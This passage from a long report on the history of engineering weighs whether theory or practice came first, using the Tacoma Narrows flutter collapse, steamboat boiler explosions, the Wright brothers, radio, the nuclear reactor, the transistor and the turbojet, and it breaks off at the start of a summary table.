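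The owners had some reason to keep the bridge open through four months of galloping. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, a mathematics course note, explains that engineers had already established that the vertical motion limited itself and was unlikely to cause serious trouble. They were right about the vertical motion, but studying it for months did little to help them predict the twisting, which destroyed the bridge about an hour after it began.

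### What the inquiry found

The federal government appointed three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, a leading bridge designer who had often worked with Moisseiff; Theodore von Karman, an authority on aeronautics; and Glenn Woodruff. They reported in March 1941 in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reprints their fifteen conclusions.

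The board found that the materials and workmanship were good and that the bridge could safely resist all the steady forces designers usually considered, including wind. It failed because wind made it oscillate, and it oscillated because it was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little of the energy of motion. The board pointed out that a structure that is stiff against a steady load may not be stiff against a moving one. It doubted that more stays would have saved such a flexible bridge, and it had some evidence that streamlining, which Farquharson had recommended, would have made the twisting worse.

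The board was less sure what had caused the motion. It thought turbulence had probably produced the vertical waves, and found no convincing evidence that they were a true instability. But it recognised that twisting, once started in a high wind, tended to grow. The twisting had probably begun when a cable band slipped at mid-span on the north side, where ties connected the deck to the cable. *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (Scanlan 2002), a history by the engineer who did most to develop the later theory, singles out an experiment in the report by Professor Dunn of Caltech. Within months of the collapse, Dunn had set a model of a slice of the deck twisting in a wind tunnel and measured how the air damped or amplified the motion, the effect that mattered most.

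In its fourteenth conclusion, the board called for more research into wind forces, but held that "sufficient knowledge and experience exist to permit the safe design of a suspension bridge". It said further research should make designs more economical. The board had a professional interest in reassuring the public, and two of its members designed or built bridges for a living. Still, it expected the research to make bridges cheaper more than safer, much as the Comet inquiry hoped that fatigue research would make cabins lighter.

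### How flutter works

Flutter is a self-feeding oscillation in which a structure's own motion makes the airflow push it further. At Tacoma it worked roughly like this:

1. The wind hit the upright face of the girder and broke away at its edges, rolling up into vortices, which are patches of spinning air at low pressure.
2. A slight twist of the deck changed where the vortices formed and how strong they were. They drifted across the deck, pulling on each part as they passed.
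3. In a slow wind these pulls, added up over a whole swing, opposed the twisting. In a faster wind their timing was different, and on balance they pulled the deck the way it was already turning.
4. A bigger twist made stronger vortices, which made the next twist bigger still.

MIT OpenCourseWare reduces this to one equation. Let θ be the angle of the deck, θ′ the speed at which the angle changes, and θ″ its acceleration. Then

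θ″ + (*b* − *a*(*v*))θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here ω sets the natural rate of twisting, *b* is structural damping (the energy lost to friction within the bridge) and *a*(*v*) is the push from wind at speed *v*. In a light wind *a* is negative, so the air helps to calm the bridge. As the wind rises, *a* passes through zero and eventually exceeds *b*. The solution is an oscillation whose size changes in proportion to e^(*kt*), where

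*k* = (*a* − *b*)/2

If *b* is larger than *a*, *k* is negative and every disturbance dies away, but if *a* is larger, even the smallest disturbance grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* exceeds *b* by 0.02 per second. The growth rate *k* is then 0.01 per second, and the amplitude doubles every ln 2/0.01, or about 69, seconds. At one swing every five seconds, each swing is only about 5 per cent bigger than the last. Yet a twist of 1 degree would reach 45 degrees in a little over six minutes if it kept growing at that rate. On real bridges, other effects slow the growth once the swings are large, which is presumably why the Tacoma deck survived for an hour.

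Engineers can make such a bridge safe in three ways. They can add damping, which raises *b*. They can change the shape of the deck, which lowers *a*. Or they can make the bridge wider or stiffer in twisting, so that *a* overtakes *b* only at wind speeds the site never reaches. The last option follows from Allan Larsen's finding, which Song and colleagues summarise, that for a deck shaped like Tacoma's, the vortices start to add energy to the twisting at a wind speed of about 4*fB*, where *f* is the number of twists per second and *B* is the width of the deck.

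With *f* at 0.2 and *B* at 12 metres, Larsen's formula gives a wind speed of about 9.6 metres per second, or 21 mph. That is half the wind speed on the day of the collapse, and the bridge had already stood in stronger winds without twisting. The ties at mid-span may have restrained the twisting until the cable band slipped. A simulation by Song and colleagues suggests another explanation. It starts from a bridge at rest and has no cable band. Vertical waves build up and level off, and only then does twisting grow exponentially. Other researchers have produced sudden twisting in models without any wind, through energy passing from large vertical waves into rotation. But the vertical waves in those models have to be started by hand, so the models can't fully explain the twisting. It is still unclear what started the twisting, though there is much less doubt about what kept it growing.

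### Resonance, the wrong explanation

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* gave a simpler explanation, comparing the bridge to a pendulum that someone taps at just the right moments. Physicists call this resonance. An outside force pushes with its own rhythm, and the response is largest when that rhythm matches the structure's natural frequency. Flutter can occur in a steady wind because the structure's own motion supplies the rhythm. In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh compare flutter to blowing steadily across a beer bottle to sound a note.

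The wind at Tacoma was not gusting in time with the bridge, so defenders of resonance needed another periodic force. They proposed the vortices that a blunt object sheds alternately from its two sides, even when it is standing still. Irvine (2009) notes that von Karman, after whom these vortices are named, was convinced that they drove the oscillations. In 1991 K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan objected in the *American Journal of Physics* that the frequency of the vortices did not match that of the bridge's oscillations.

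| Motion | Cycles per second |
|---|---|
| Vortices shed by a stationary deck in a 42 mph wind | about 1 |
| Vertical waves on the morning of 7 November | about 0.6 |
| Twisting before the collapse | about 0.2 |

The top figure comes from a standard rule that gives the shedding frequency as *Sv*/*D*, where *v* is the wind speed, *D* is the depth of the girder and *S* is a number that depends on the girder's shape. Cheruku puts *S* at 0.11. By the same rule, the vortices would have matched the frequency of the twisting in a wind of about 10 mph. If resonance had been the cause, the bridge should have twisted itself apart in a light wind and been safer in a gale, whereas flutter gets worse as the wind rises.

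Vortices probably did drive the less dangerous motion, the vertical waves. Song and colleagues attribute these waves to lock-in, in which the deck's motion makes vortices form at the same frequency as that motion. The 1941 board had blamed turbulence, so it seems to have been wrong about these waves too.

The resonance explanation persisted for decades. David Halliday and Robert Resnick put it in their physics textbooks in the early 1960s, with photographs of the bridge, and a popular classroom film repeated it. Song and colleagues found it in a 2016 fluid mechanics textbook. They also list a 2018 edition of a well-known physics textbook as making similar statements, 78 years after the collapse and 27 years after Billah and Scanlan's correction.

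Engineers built safe suspension bridges before textbooks explained the collapse correctly. The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in October 1950, with open trusses 33 feet deep, a wider deck, and gratings in the roadway to let the wind through. The Mackinac Bridge in Michigan followed in 1957 and the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York in 1964. Even Farquharson, who knew the motion well, called it an "intense resonant oscillation" after more wind-tunnel tests, according to *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by Washington State's transport department (WSDOT). A wind-tunnel test can show whether a model flutters even if the engineer misnames the motion, so good tests and plenty of steel could make a bridge safe without the right explanation.

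A designer who relied only on the mistaken resonance explanation could still have built an unsafe bridge. They would have checked that, at the expected wind speed, the frequency of vortex shedding differed from the bridge's natural frequency. The first Tacoma bridge passes that check at 42 mph, the wind speed at which it collapsed.

### Who already knew

Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* gives the cause of the collapse as "Limited knowledge". That is fair to Moisseiff, who said he was completely at a loss to explain what had happened. But the entry does not show whether anyone else had the knowledge that the designers lacked.

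Wind had been wrecking suspension bridges for a century. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed the record in *Engineering News-Record* and concluded that the old difficulties "had simply been forgotten". The last major case was the Niagara-Clifton Bridge, which fell in 1889. John Roebling had deliberately designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable in wind, and late nineteenth-century engineers had generally moved towards stiff, heavy decks. Nobody could have used this craft rule to calculate the wind speed at which a given deck would flutter, but Moisseiff would have kept the trusses if he had followed it. Engineers who have studied Eldridge's design told WSDOT that a bridge built to it would still be standing, though nobody can test this.

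The designers of the 1930s knew that earlier bridges had fallen, but they blamed heavy traffic and poor workmanship. The historian David Billington, whom WSDOT quotes, found among them "almost no recognition that wind created vertical movement at all". A craft rule is easy to lose because it does not include the reason for following it. When deflection theory showed that deep trusses did little to help bridges carry traffic, engineers took the trusses to be waste.

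Unlike Finch, Ammann wrote that any structure of a new size raises problems for which "neither theory nor practical experience furnish an adequate guide". But his own board's report fits Finch's view better, because designers had relevant experience and misjudged how far it applied. According to the report, wind had proved disastrous to lighter and shorter suspension bridges, and designers had not realised it could affect one as large as Tacoma's.

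Aeronautical engineers already had a theory of flutter, which had shaken the wings, tails and bracing wires of aircraft in the First World War. Birnbaum and Wagner in Germany, and Frazer, Duncan and Glauert in England, worked on the mathematics in the 1920s, and by 1935 Theodore Theodorsen in the United States had published an analysis for thin wings. In 1932 J. P. Den Hartog explained why power lines coated with sleet gallop in the wind, and gave a simple test for whether a shape would gallop. All the main ideas needed to suspect the Tacoma deck were in print before Moisseiff designed it, including the idea that a steady wind can produce negative damping.

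It is harder to say how much this would have helped, because Theodorsen's formulas assume that air flows smoothly over a thin wing, which it does not do over a deck with an 8-foot wall at each edge. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University applied the wing theory to the Tacoma collapse anyway, a use of it that Scanlan calls "clearly misapplied". If an aeronautical engineer had joined the design team in 1938, he would probably have calculated the wrong flutter speed, but he might well have put a model of the deck in a wind tunnel and set it twisting, as Dunn did soon after the collapse.

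On this evidence, existing knowledge could probably have saved the first Tacoma bridge if its designers had known more about earlier bridge failures or consulted an aerodynamicist. The case therefore supports better teaching and more contact between professions at least as strongly as it supports research. In 1940 nobody could accurately predict flutter for a blunt deck, but engineers would need to do that only when they wanted to build slender bridges again.

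### From wind tunnels to flutter coefficients

The first general remedy was testing. During the 1950s Farquharson and a colleague, Vincent, built models of sections of several bridge decks and mounted them on springs in a wind tunnel. The Golden Gate model, like the Tacoma one, proved strongly unstable in twisting. Around 1955 engineers added a horizontal truss along the bottom of the Golden Gate's deck. Scanlan still rated the bridge's stability as only marginally acceptable, and later tests suggested that streamlined edges could substantially raise the wind speed at which it would flutter. The tests served safety by revealing a danger in a bridge that thousands of people were already using. The United States government now requires wind-tunnel analysis of a model for every bridge it helps fund.

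A model test applies to one design. In 1971 Scanlan and his student Tomko published a way to get more out of it. They kept the form of the wing-flutter equations, in which the force on the wing is a sum of terms for its position and speed. But they gave up trying to calculate the coefficients from theory, and measured them by watching how the motion of a model died away or grew. For twisting alone, the important coefficient is the one Scanlan writes as *A*₂*. It gives the wind's push in the flutter equation as

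*a* = ρ*B*⁴ω*A*₂* / (2*I*)

where ρ is the density of air and *I* the deck's resistance to being spun, per metre of length. A negative *A*₂* means that the air calms the deck, and a positive one means that it feeds the twisting. With Tacoma's dimensions the other terms multiply to about 0.1 per second. A coefficient of 0.2 would thus be enough to double the motion every 69 seconds, as in the earlier example, if the bridge had no damping of its own.

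Engineers measure up to 18 such coefficients at a range of wind speeds. They then add up the forces along the whole span for dozens of possible vibration patterns, and a computer finds the wind speed at which one of these vibrations starts to grow. Two groups of researchers used this approach on Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, which had the longest span in the world when Scanlan wrote. They predicted the response of a 1:100 model of the whole bridge to well within 10 per cent.

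Like the crack-growth law for metals, this is a measured regularity built on a theoretical framework. It predicts well for decks like those engineers have tested, but it doesn't explain the flow. A known weakness is that air moves differently around small objects than around large ones. The Reynolds number, which describes this effect, can be wrong by several orders of magnitude in a wind-tunnel model. Engineers usually assume that this doesn't matter for sharp-edged decks, because the air separates at the edge at any scale. Scanlan called that assumption mostly unverified. Song and colleagues rely on it too, since their simulation ran at about a three-hundredth of the true Reynolds number.

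Scanlan reported in 2002 that wind had caused no comparable catastrophe since 1940, and he credited the new engineering art. But much of the safety came earlier and more simply, from deep trusses and basic model tests. Later measurements let designers use less steel again, with decks that were streamlined or had a slot down the middle to even out the pressure above and below.

### The Messina Strait

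The proposed bridge between Sicily and the Italian mainland would depend on this knowledge more than any bridge yet built. Its main span would be 3,300 metres, nearly four times Tacoma's and about 1,300 metres longer than the current record, held by the 1915 Çanakkale Bridge in Turkey. The deck would be 60 metres wide, carry road and rail, and have to withstand winds of 60 metres per second, according to Realtid's *Världens längsta bro*.

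A rough calculation shows why extra steel would not be enough. Where the cables supply nearly all the stiffness, the rate of twisting falls with about the square root of the span, so a bridge like Tacoma's stretched to 3,300 metres would twist about 0.1 times a second. Larsen's formula then gives a wind speed for the start of flutter of 4 × 0.1 × 60, or 24 metres per second, well under half the required speed. Deep trusses would help much less than they did in 1950, because the girders' share of the stiffness shrinks as the waves in the deck get longer. The designers need a deck whose shape keeps the wind from adding energy to the motion, and they can find one only by measuring or calculating the airflow. Understanding the airflow therefore makes a bridge of this length possible as well as safe.

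Construction of the Messina Strait bridge has not started. Italy's Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, rejected the plans in October 2025. The government chose to correct the problems the court had raised, which set the project back eight months, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). In August 2026 the country's Higher Council of Public Works unanimously let the project move on to detailed design, according to il Giornale's *Ponte sullo Stretto, via libera unanime alla progettazione esecutiva* (2026). On 2 December the infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, said that a committee of ministers still had to confirm that the project and its funding were in place, and that the Court of Auditors then had to certify the paperwork. He expected news early in 2027, according to StrettoWeb's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini svela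 i tempi a Porta a Porta* (2026).

A local mayor and the company behind the bridge disagree about whether the design has kept up with the science. Giusy Caminiti, mayor of Villa San Giovanni on the mainland side, complained in CityNow's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Caminiti* (2026) that science and technology had advanced since 2004 and that the project needed a genuine update. The company replied the next day, in CityNow's *Ponte sullo Stretto, la società replica alla sindaca di Villa* (2026), that it had updated the design in 2024, that the bridge had been tested in seven wind tunnels in five countries, and that the American firm Parsons had checked the calculations by different methods. The company has an interest in defending the design, but testing in several laboratories is a sensible guard against one laboratory's mistakes. It is less help with the scale effect that worried Scanlan, because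 every tunnel had to use a model far smaller than the bridge.

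## Which came first in other technologies, the theory or the machine

The Comet and the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge are famous for failing, so they show little about how technologies begin. Steam power is a better test, because people built engines for more than a century before anyone developed thermodynamics, and their boilers kept exploding for reasons nobody understood.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

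Thomas Newcomen built his first known engine in 1712 to pump water out of an English coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the vacuum. Nobody had a theory of heat engines yet, but natural philosophers had known for more than fifty years that air has weight and can push hard against a vacuum. Historians disagree about how much of this knowledge reached Newcomen, an ironmonger.

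Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder on every stroke and wasted steam heating it again. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He developed the condenser around 1765 and patented it in 1769, according to History Skills' *The dangers and disasters of early steam technology*. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson (1992) writes in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* that Watt was unique among early engine inventors in his contact with scientists who studied heat. One of them was Joseph Black, who had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter. Watt later wrote that Black's theory had not suggested the condenser, though Black's knowledge and way of reasoning had helped him.

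Watt's patent expired in 1800. Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built engines in which high-pressure steam pushed the piston directly. Only in 1824 did Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, publish the principle at the root of thermodynamics: the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In the form that later physicists gave it, the limit is

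maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*_cold / *T*_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Carnot still believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, and few people read him until Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the theory around 1850.

The formula helps explain the advantage of high pressure. Steam at 5 psi above the atmosphere is at about 108°C. With a condenser at 40°C, an engine using it can turn at most 18 per cent of its heat into work. At 110 psi the steam is at about 174°C and the limit rises to 30 per cent. But many high-pressure engines had no condenser and released their steam at 100°C, which lowered the limit to about 17 per cent. These engines were useful because they were small and cheap for the power they produced. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) describe them as well suited to the rivers of the American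 West, where fuel was plentiful and money and skill were scarce.

Engineers also improved the efficiency of steam engines without Carnot's theory. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, they used higher pressures, let the steam expand further in the cylinder and published monthly figures on each other's engines. The work they got from a bushel of coal roughly tripled between the 1810s and the 1840s. Thermodynamics later helped engineers improve efficiency further. Rudolf Diesel set out in the early 1890s to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up much of the plan, but his engine of 1897 turned about a quarter of the fuel's energy into work, far more than steam engines did. LeCun is right that the steam engine came before thermodynamics, and the theory mainly helped improve engines' performance.

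### Why boilers exploded

Thermodynamics can be used to calculate the limit on an engine's efficiency, but not when its boiler will burst. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had kept to low pressures, which they considered safer, and they petitioned Parliament to ban high-pressure engines, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering*. They also had a business to protect, and Trevithick complained that they exaggerated his accidents.

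One of those accidents happened at Greenwich in September 1803. According to Richard Hills's *Power from Steam*, quoted in *why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), the boy trained to run the engine went off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick responded by fitting a lead plug that would melt and let the steam out if the boiler got too hot. Engine builders adopted such plugs along with safety valves, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson says this was because the engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and assumed operators were competent, when many were poorly trained and had a financial incentive to override the safety devices.

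The federal Commissioner of Patents counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed 2,562 people. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, Congress discussed a resolution to bar high-pressure engines from steamboats. It died partly because members had almost no information about engines and boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

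In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed some 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. It was the federal government's first research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues report three main results:

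- Water in a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen and then explode, as many people believed.
- Squirting water into very hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. The popular theory was that the water would flash into steam and burst the boiler. (The water does turn to steam, but it takes the heat it needs from the steam already there.)
- A boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure.

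A simple calculation makes the third result less surprising. A cylinder of radius *r* and wall thickness *t* holding a pressure *p* carries a stress around its circumference of

σ = *pr*/*t*

A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 psi the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or about 9,200 psi, roughly a fifth of the strength of good wrought iron. Rivet holes and rust reduced that margin. If the water fell low enough for flames to heat bare metal, the iron lost most of its strength, and a boiler could burst at its ordinary working pressure. Low water was common at docks, because the feed pump ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning.

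### What made steamboats safer

The Franklin Institute published the first part of its report in 1836. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati killed 151 people. The law required inspections but gave no criteria for them, and the inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. A stronger law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. The law also limited working pressure to 110 psi, required boats to carry a safety valve in a locked case, and had inspectors license engineers.

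To test whether these laws worked, Langlois and colleagues divided the number of explosions by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their yearly figures, added together, give about 38 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825–29, 8 in 1848–52 and 2 in 1856–60. Most of the fall therefore came before the 1852 law. Craftsmen had replaced cast-iron boiler ends with wrought iron, and owners had bought separate "doctor pumps" that kept feeding water while the boat was at the dock. Steamboat men had long known from experience that low water in the boiler and explosions went together, though they could not explain why, so a craft rule was enough to justify the pump.

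The study detected an effect from the 1852 law but not from the 1838 law. The explosion rate in 1853 was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, and in 1860 it was a little over half the predicted rate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study is a first draft with only 36 yearly figures, and something else may have changed in the early 1850s.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have contributed more than federal regulation, but their data give little support for this. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents circulated long extracts in an edition of 10,000. If those extracts had quickly made boats safer, explosions should have dropped around 1850. Langlois and colleagues looked for a break in that year and found none that they could distinguish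 from chance. The research may still have helped more gradually, and it had influenced Congress.

In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had only about twice the population. Leveson attributes Britain's lower death toll to its enforcement of high standards. American engineers could read the same books, so research alone cannot explain the gap. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, which gave states rules on design and materials that they could enforce.

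### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson warned in a 1992 paper that software was repeating this history. Engines improved faster than the understanding of boilers, and builders then added safety devices whose makers did not know what caused accidents. Leveson thought computer hardware had similarly outpaced software engineering. (The IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.)

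Her main example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority's answer. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs. But if one input in 10,000 is hard enough to make all three fail, the whole system will fail at least once in 10,000 runs, over thirty times as often. Engineers had borrowed the idea from electronic hardware, where voting protects against random breakdowns. Design mistakes need not be random, and several experiments had cast doubt on the assumption that programmers make them independently.

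Leveson's other case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers removed the usual hardware safety locks because they trusted the software. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave several patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer eventually put hardware locks back. Like the doctor pump, this fix relied on the old rule that no single fault should be able to cause an accident.

Her history of steam needs some correction. The Franklin Institute had explained a good deal about boilers before most engineers had heard of Carnot, so safety research did not simply lag behind performance theory. Engine builders had raised performance without much of either. She also accepts Watt's view that high pressure was the danger, but Langlois and colleagues note that in the early years low-pressure boilers had injured more Americans. (Without knowing how many people travelled on each kind of boat,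 nobody can tell from this which was safer.)

Leveson argues that better knowledge of steam made engines both more effective and safer, and she bases her case for more research on both benefits. She also gives an example from software in which theory added capability. Programmers once wrote a new parser, the program that works out the structure of code, for each computer language. Formal theories of grammar then let them build tools that generate parsers automatically.

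### What the Wright brothers measured

When the Wright brothers started work in 1899, they relied on published data. They calculated the lift of a wing from

*L* = *k S V*² *C*_L

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing's area in square feet, *V* the speed in miles per hour, and *C*_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The accepted value of *k*, known as Smeaton's coefficient, was 0.005. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

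The brothers calculated from their flights that *k* was closer to 0.0033. The error in *k* accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so *C*_L must also have been wrong by a factor of about two. They had taken *C*_L from tables by the German engineer Otto Lilienthal. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers later found these tables largely correct. The most likely explanation is that the tables were accurate for Lilienthal's wing but much less so for the Wrights' wing, which had different proportions.

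In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a small wind tunnel and balances to measure lift and drag. They cut between 100 and 200 model wings from thin steel and tested them quickly. They then chose a smaller set, between 30 and 50 depending on the account, and varied one feature at a time. They found that the pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted earlier results.

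They checked this with a weather vane made of two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each plate would stand at 40 degrees to the wind when the vane pointed straight into it. According to the old data, the vane would correct a small turn. According to theirs, the plate now at the smaller angle to the wind would be under more pressure, and the vane would swing further until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. The vane swung as their data predicted. Their tables had predicted the result of a test they had not yet tried, so the tables count as understanding in this report's sense, though only as a measured regularity.

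The Wrights also needed a propeller, and they recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that they had expected to borrow a theory from marine engineers. They found that after a century of ship propellers there were only empirical formulas. They could not run a long series of trials, so they spent months debating and working out their own theory, which treated each blade as a wing moving along a spiral. Their first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of their rivals Hiram Maxim and Samuel Langley. The engine had little power to spare, so the theory helped make the first flight possible.

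Theorists could not yet explain lift. Wilhelm Kutta in Germany began to develop the modern theory in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia generalized it in 1906. It gives the lift on each metre of wing as air density × speed × circulation, where circulation measures how much faster the air moves over the wing than under it. Culick (2003) notes in *The Wright Brothers* that Lilienthal's measurements had contributed to Kutta's first paper, so experiments on flight helped to produce the theory.

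Culick also points out that neither the brothers nor their rivals wrote down the equations for an aircraft's rotation, so they could not calculate whether it would return to level flight after a gust. The brothers had deliberately avoided self-righting designs and given the pilot control in every direction. Their machine flew, but in 1904 it would sometimes roll over in a turn whatever the pilot did. G. H. Bryan published a general theory of aircraft stability in 1911, when aircraft were already flying. It did more for safety than the theory of lift did.

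### Propeller data without a complete theory

Other engineers still relied on experiments after the Wrights developed their propeller theory. From 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University, beginning with 48 designs. They systematically varied blade shape, air speed and rotation speed, as Just Car Guy's *the durand lesley propeller collection* (2015) describes. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti used this work as a case study in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, where he argued that engineers vary conditions in this way to get the numbers they need when no adequate theory exists.

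The method still depends on some theory. Durand and Lesley could compare models with real propellers because efficiency depends mainly on the blade's shape and on the ratio

*V* / (*nD*)

where *V* is flight speed, *n* the number of turns per second and *D* the diameter. A model one-third the size, turning three times as fast in the same wind, has the same ratio and should have nearly the same efficiency. This rule of similarity doesn't explain how the propeller works, but without it the engineers would have needed a new table for every size and speed.

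In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley later checked their data against calculations that treated each section of a blade as a small wing. They called the state of the necessary corrections "far from satisfactory". *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, another study for the same government committee, looked for a mechanism behind the results and found that in normal flight the speed of the air thrown back rose linearly with blade tip speed. By then, designers had been using the tables for years to match propellers to engines and aircraft. The most useful knowledge for improving propellers was thus a measured regularity, which researchers had sought deliberately, without an accident to prompt them.

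### Radio, the reactor and the transistor

The best evidence against LeCun comes from devices whose theory came first. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell published equations implying that electrical disturbances travel through space as waves. He calculated their speed from electrical measurements alone and got about 311,000 kilometres per second, close to the speed of light, which two French physicists had measured at about 315,000 and 298,000. Heinrich Hertz set out to test the theory and in 1887 and 1888 produced such waves with a spark. He detected them with a wire loop with a tiny gap and found their wavelength by bouncing them off a metal sheet. Guglielmo Marconi began turning the laboratory equipment into a wireless telegraph in the mid-1890s.

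An inventor might have found radio by accident. In 1879 David Hughes in London heard clicks in a telephone earpiece when he made sparks hundreds of yards away. Visitors from the Royal Society told him it was an ordinary effect of one circuit on another nearby, and he put off publishing for twenty years. He had a crude radio link but no theory that could persuade others it was something new. But theory was a poor guide to radio's range. Physicists expected the waves to travel in straight lines, so they would not follow the Earth's curve. Marconi reported a signal across the Atlantic in 1901, and Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed only afterwards that a layer of the upper atmosphere had bent it back.

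The nuclear reactor owed more to theory than radio did. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Other physicists soon found that each split released neutrons that could split more nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

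A nuclear chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new splittings that each split nucleus causes. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi built small piles of uranium and graphite, measured the neutrons inside them, and calculated how large a pile had to be to reach *k* = 1. The final pile contained more than 300 tonnes of very pure graphite. Nobody would have arrived at it through chance and small improvements.

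The builders used the same theory to control the reactor. On the first run *k* was about 1.0006 and the reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. If all the neutrons had appeared at once, it would have doubled every second or so, too fast for anyone to move a control rod in time. Physicists had discovered in 1939 that some of the neutrons, under 1 per cent, emerge seconds later. That delay slows the reaction as long as *k* stays very close to 1. In this case the same knowledge let the builders make the reactor work and keep it safe, and they had it before they started.

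The transistor is a less clear case, because theory guided the search but the first working device did not operate as planned. Between 1928 and 1931 Felix Bloch and Alan Wilson used quantum theory to explain how electrons move through crystals and why some crystals conduct only a little. After the Second World War a group at Bell Laboratories, led by William Shockley, used this theory to look for a solid-state amplifier. Shockley's first design failed. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface were preventing it from working, and in December 1947, while investigating that idea, he and Walter Brattain made an amplifier from germanium and two closely spaced contacts. Shockley then designed a different kind, the junction transistor, on paper, and his colleagues built one in 1950.

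Radio operators had used crystal detectors for decades without quantum theory, and in the early 1920s Oleg Losev in Russia got crystals to amplify signals. Trial and error could evidently produce a solid-state amplifier, but Losev's crystals were unreliable and nobody knew how to improve them. Quantum theory contributed more to the junction transistor than to the first transistor.

### The turbojet and the presumptive anomaly

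In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the jet engine to define a "presumptive anomaly", in which science shows, before a working technology has failed, that it will reach a limit or that a different one would do better. In the late 1920s, propellers and piston engines worked well and were still improving. But aerodynamic theory suggested that streamlined aircraft could fly much faster, and that propellers would perform poorly at those speeds.

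The reason lies in the speed of the blade tips, which move forward and around at once:

tip speed = √(*V*² + (π*nD*)²)

The tips of a propeller 3 metres across, turning 25 times a second, circle at 236 metres per second. When the aircraft flies at 100 metres per second (224 miles per hour), the tips move through the air at 256 metres per second. At 200 metres per second they move at 309, which is faster than sound in the cold air where such an aircraft would fly. When the tips get near the speed of sound, air piles up into shock waves and the propeller wastes much of its power.

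Theory also suggested that a gas turbine might work. In this kind of engine, the turbine drives the compressor, and only the leftover power is useful. Suppose that in an ideal machine the turbine produces 100 units of power and the compressor needs 50. If each is 70 per cent efficient, the turbine produces 70 and the compressor needs 71, so the engine cannot keep itself running. At 85 per cent, the turbine produces 85 and the compressor needs 59, leaving 26. A modest improvement in the blades could therefore make a useless engine practical. In 1926 A. A. Griffith published a paper on compressors with blades shaped like wings, according to How It Works' *How has the jet engine evolved?*

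Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force pilot, took a jet design to the British Air Ministry in 1929. The ministry turned it down, which How It Works attributes to a mathematical error. Hans von Ohain began similar work in Germany in 1933 without knowing of Whittle's work. His engine powered the first jet flight, in a Heinkel He 178 on 27 August 1939, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006).

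Calculations had also discouraged people from pursuing the jet. In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards worked out that at 250 miles per hour a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine. He was roughly right about that speed, but Whittle imagined a much faster aircraft flying much higher, where the same physics favoured the jet. Theory led him towards the jet without any crash or worn-out part to prompt him.

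### How LeCun's examples hold up

| Technology and first working device | Theory before the device? | Theory used to improve performance | Theory used to prevent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
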